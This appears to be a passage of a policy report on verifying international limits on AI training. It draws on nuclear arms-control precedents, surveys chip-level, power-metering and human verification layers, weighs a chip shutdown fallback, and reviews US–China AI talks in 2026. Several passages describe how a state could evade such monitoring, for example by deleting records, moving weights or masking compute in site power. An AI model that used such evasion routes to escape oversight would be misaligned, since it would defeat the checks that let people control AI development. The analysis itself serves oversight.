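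Environmental sampling has no real counterpart in verifying AI training. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories can find uranium particles on the cloth and measure their enrichment, sometimes years after the work ended. Computation produces heat and draws power, but both traces disappear soon after the chips stop. Only the records and the weights last, and the Prover can delete the records and copy the weights to another site, so an inspector who arrives after the training run may find nothing.

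The IAEA also rewards compliance through its Technical Cooperation Programme, which gives members in good standing access to nuclear technology, material and training. Krawec suggests studying an AI equivalent. Losing such access would add to the penalty for being caught, though it would matter little to a state that already leads in AI.

### Three decades of simple electronics

An inspector has to measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a nuclear warhead, but a detailed measurement can reveal the warhead's design. Arms control researchers therefore worked on the information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement and displays only pass or fail. The host has to be sure the device doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector has to be sure the host hasn't rigged the result.

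The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such equipment together between 1996 and 2002 and demonstrated prototypes, but never put the system into use. Researchers at Princeton later built a detector around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that powered early Apple computers. Both sides could examine the 6502 closely because it has only a few thousand transistors, whereas an H100 has roughly twenty million times as many. It is also very unlikely that the 6502's makers designed it to sabotage a treaty decades later.

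After about three decades of this work, no treaty yet relies on an information barrier to count warheads. This precedent is discouraging for an AI chip that two rivals would both trust, but more encouraging for designs in which a very simple machine checks the output of a complex one, as in the evaluation room that Cankaya proposes.

Baker had earlier reviewed the record of three types of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) and concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed successfully. To prepare, states need affordable and secure ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They also need an initial, incomplete verification system whose gaps they can close quickly once they have the political will.

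The information barrier shows how long the first part can take, but the second part has a better precedent in the American-Soviet missile agreements of 1972. Those agreements relied on satellites and other means that needed no access to the other side's territory, and the two governments took another 15 years to accept inspectors at missile sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into three groups that would suit a similar progression: those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about the hardware itself. However, an AI agreement that began with satellites could enforce only a high limit, because satellites tend to miss smaller sites.

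### Six layers and three forecasts

Baker and colleagues based their 2025 study on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They propose six verification layers that they describe as largely independent. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one failed.

| Layer | How ready it is | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Some versions are already common | Working out what private code does; getting secure designs into leading chips |
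| Network taps between chips | Some versions could be added to existing chips | Showing that a cluster did only the declared work |
| Power meters and similar sensors, combined with repeated work | Could be added to existing chips | Predicting the power that honest work should use; detecting data made to fool the check |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to introduce | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
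| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | States already do it | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that Provers will be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but these solutions still have to withstand attempts to defeat them. They recommend pilot programmes with companies, and contests in which outside teams attack the equipment.

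The chance of exposing a violation depends on how independent the layers are. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of exposing a violation. Six independent layers would then expose it 98% of the time. If the technical layers don't work yet, the remaining three would expose it 88% of the time. But whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same employees. If a government frightens them all into silence, only intelligence is left, and the chance falls to 50%.

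The study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months do about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The study's conclusion that states could eventually become confident of compliance therefore applies to large projects, and doesn't show that anyone could enforce the treaty's limit.

Despite making pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could, with serious effort, verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that the ideal tools are not yet feasible but that physical inspections can often substitute for them.

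All three expect verification to be possible in some form, but they differ on what could make up for immature technology. Scher and Thiergart would use more intrusive access, Harack and colleagues count on a large and rapid investment, and Baker and colleagues would rely on employees and intelligence services while the devices improve. Which view is right depends partly on politics, because intrusive access isn't available if rival states refuse to admit inspectors.

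The forecast of a few years seems to conflict with the six to ten years that other researchers expect for purpose-built chips. Much of the difference probably comes from the equipment each group has in mind, since companies can add taps, sensors and guards to a data centre without waiting for new chips. The estimates also depend on someone funding the work and starting soon. They are informed judgements by a small group of specialists who read and cite one another, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate experiments.

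### Switching the chips off

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a fallback that doesn't require any of the unfinished technology. If inspectors can't verify how chips are being used, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

That claim is much easier to test. A Prover that secretly ran 130 H100s for ninety days, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, would draw about 130 kilowatts, including cooling. At a busy 100-megawatt site, this is about 0.1% of the load and normal fluctuations would hide it, but even a basic meter would reveal it at a site that should be powering only lights and cameras. Seals also become useful again, because an intact seal on a disconnected power cable shows that nobody has reconnected it. The inspectors don't need to see any code, data or weights, and neither side has to trust the other's chips.

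Idling the chips would stop all their work, including work that the treaty allows. If a site like the $9.3 billion Colossus 1 lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $5 million of the investment, not counting lost revenue or the services that customers lose. The burden would also fall mostly on the United States, which has far more AI chips than China. An American government might reasonably see this as a demand to give up its lead.

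Switched-off chips also remain available to a state that decides to leave the treaty. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactor at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors, and within about two months it had restarted the reactor. The monitoring worked, since the world knew at once. With chips, the warning could be much shorter, since a hundred thousand H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit within hours of being switched back on. Storing the chips away from any large power supply would delay a restart.

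Despite the cost, a shutdown makes sense as a fallback for older chips that nobody can equip with secure monitoring. It also gives their owners a strong reason to accept taps and inspections, because chips that inspectors can verify may keep running. A shutdown does not affect chips the Verifier has never found.

### What China and the United States have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but they haven't announced any limit on training. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree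 to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. As a source of evidence, the channel resembles the IAEA's voluntary reports because each side chooses what to disclose. An absence of alerts therefore doesn't show that nothing has gone wrong.

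BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests they remained far apart on anything more binding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI. He described no way to check this. An inspector would need access to a rival's military command, and even a complete record might not show whether an officer had considered a decision or only approved the AI's output.

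Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles. This shows that rivals can start with an arrangement that requires no verification, though it doesn't mean that an AI treaty will follow.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper describing three complementary approaches to verification. The first relies on oversight, presumably by auditors and inspectors, the second on proof, which would include cryptographic evidence about a computation, and the third on infrastructure, such as chips and data centres. They say the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could do this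 research in a way both trust. Joint development could reduce the fear that one side has hidden something in the equipment, but the paper doesn't commit either government to anything.

There is also support within China for outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for tamper-evident records that aren't held by the developer alone. Dong adds that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs can't yet cover the whole training run of a large language model.
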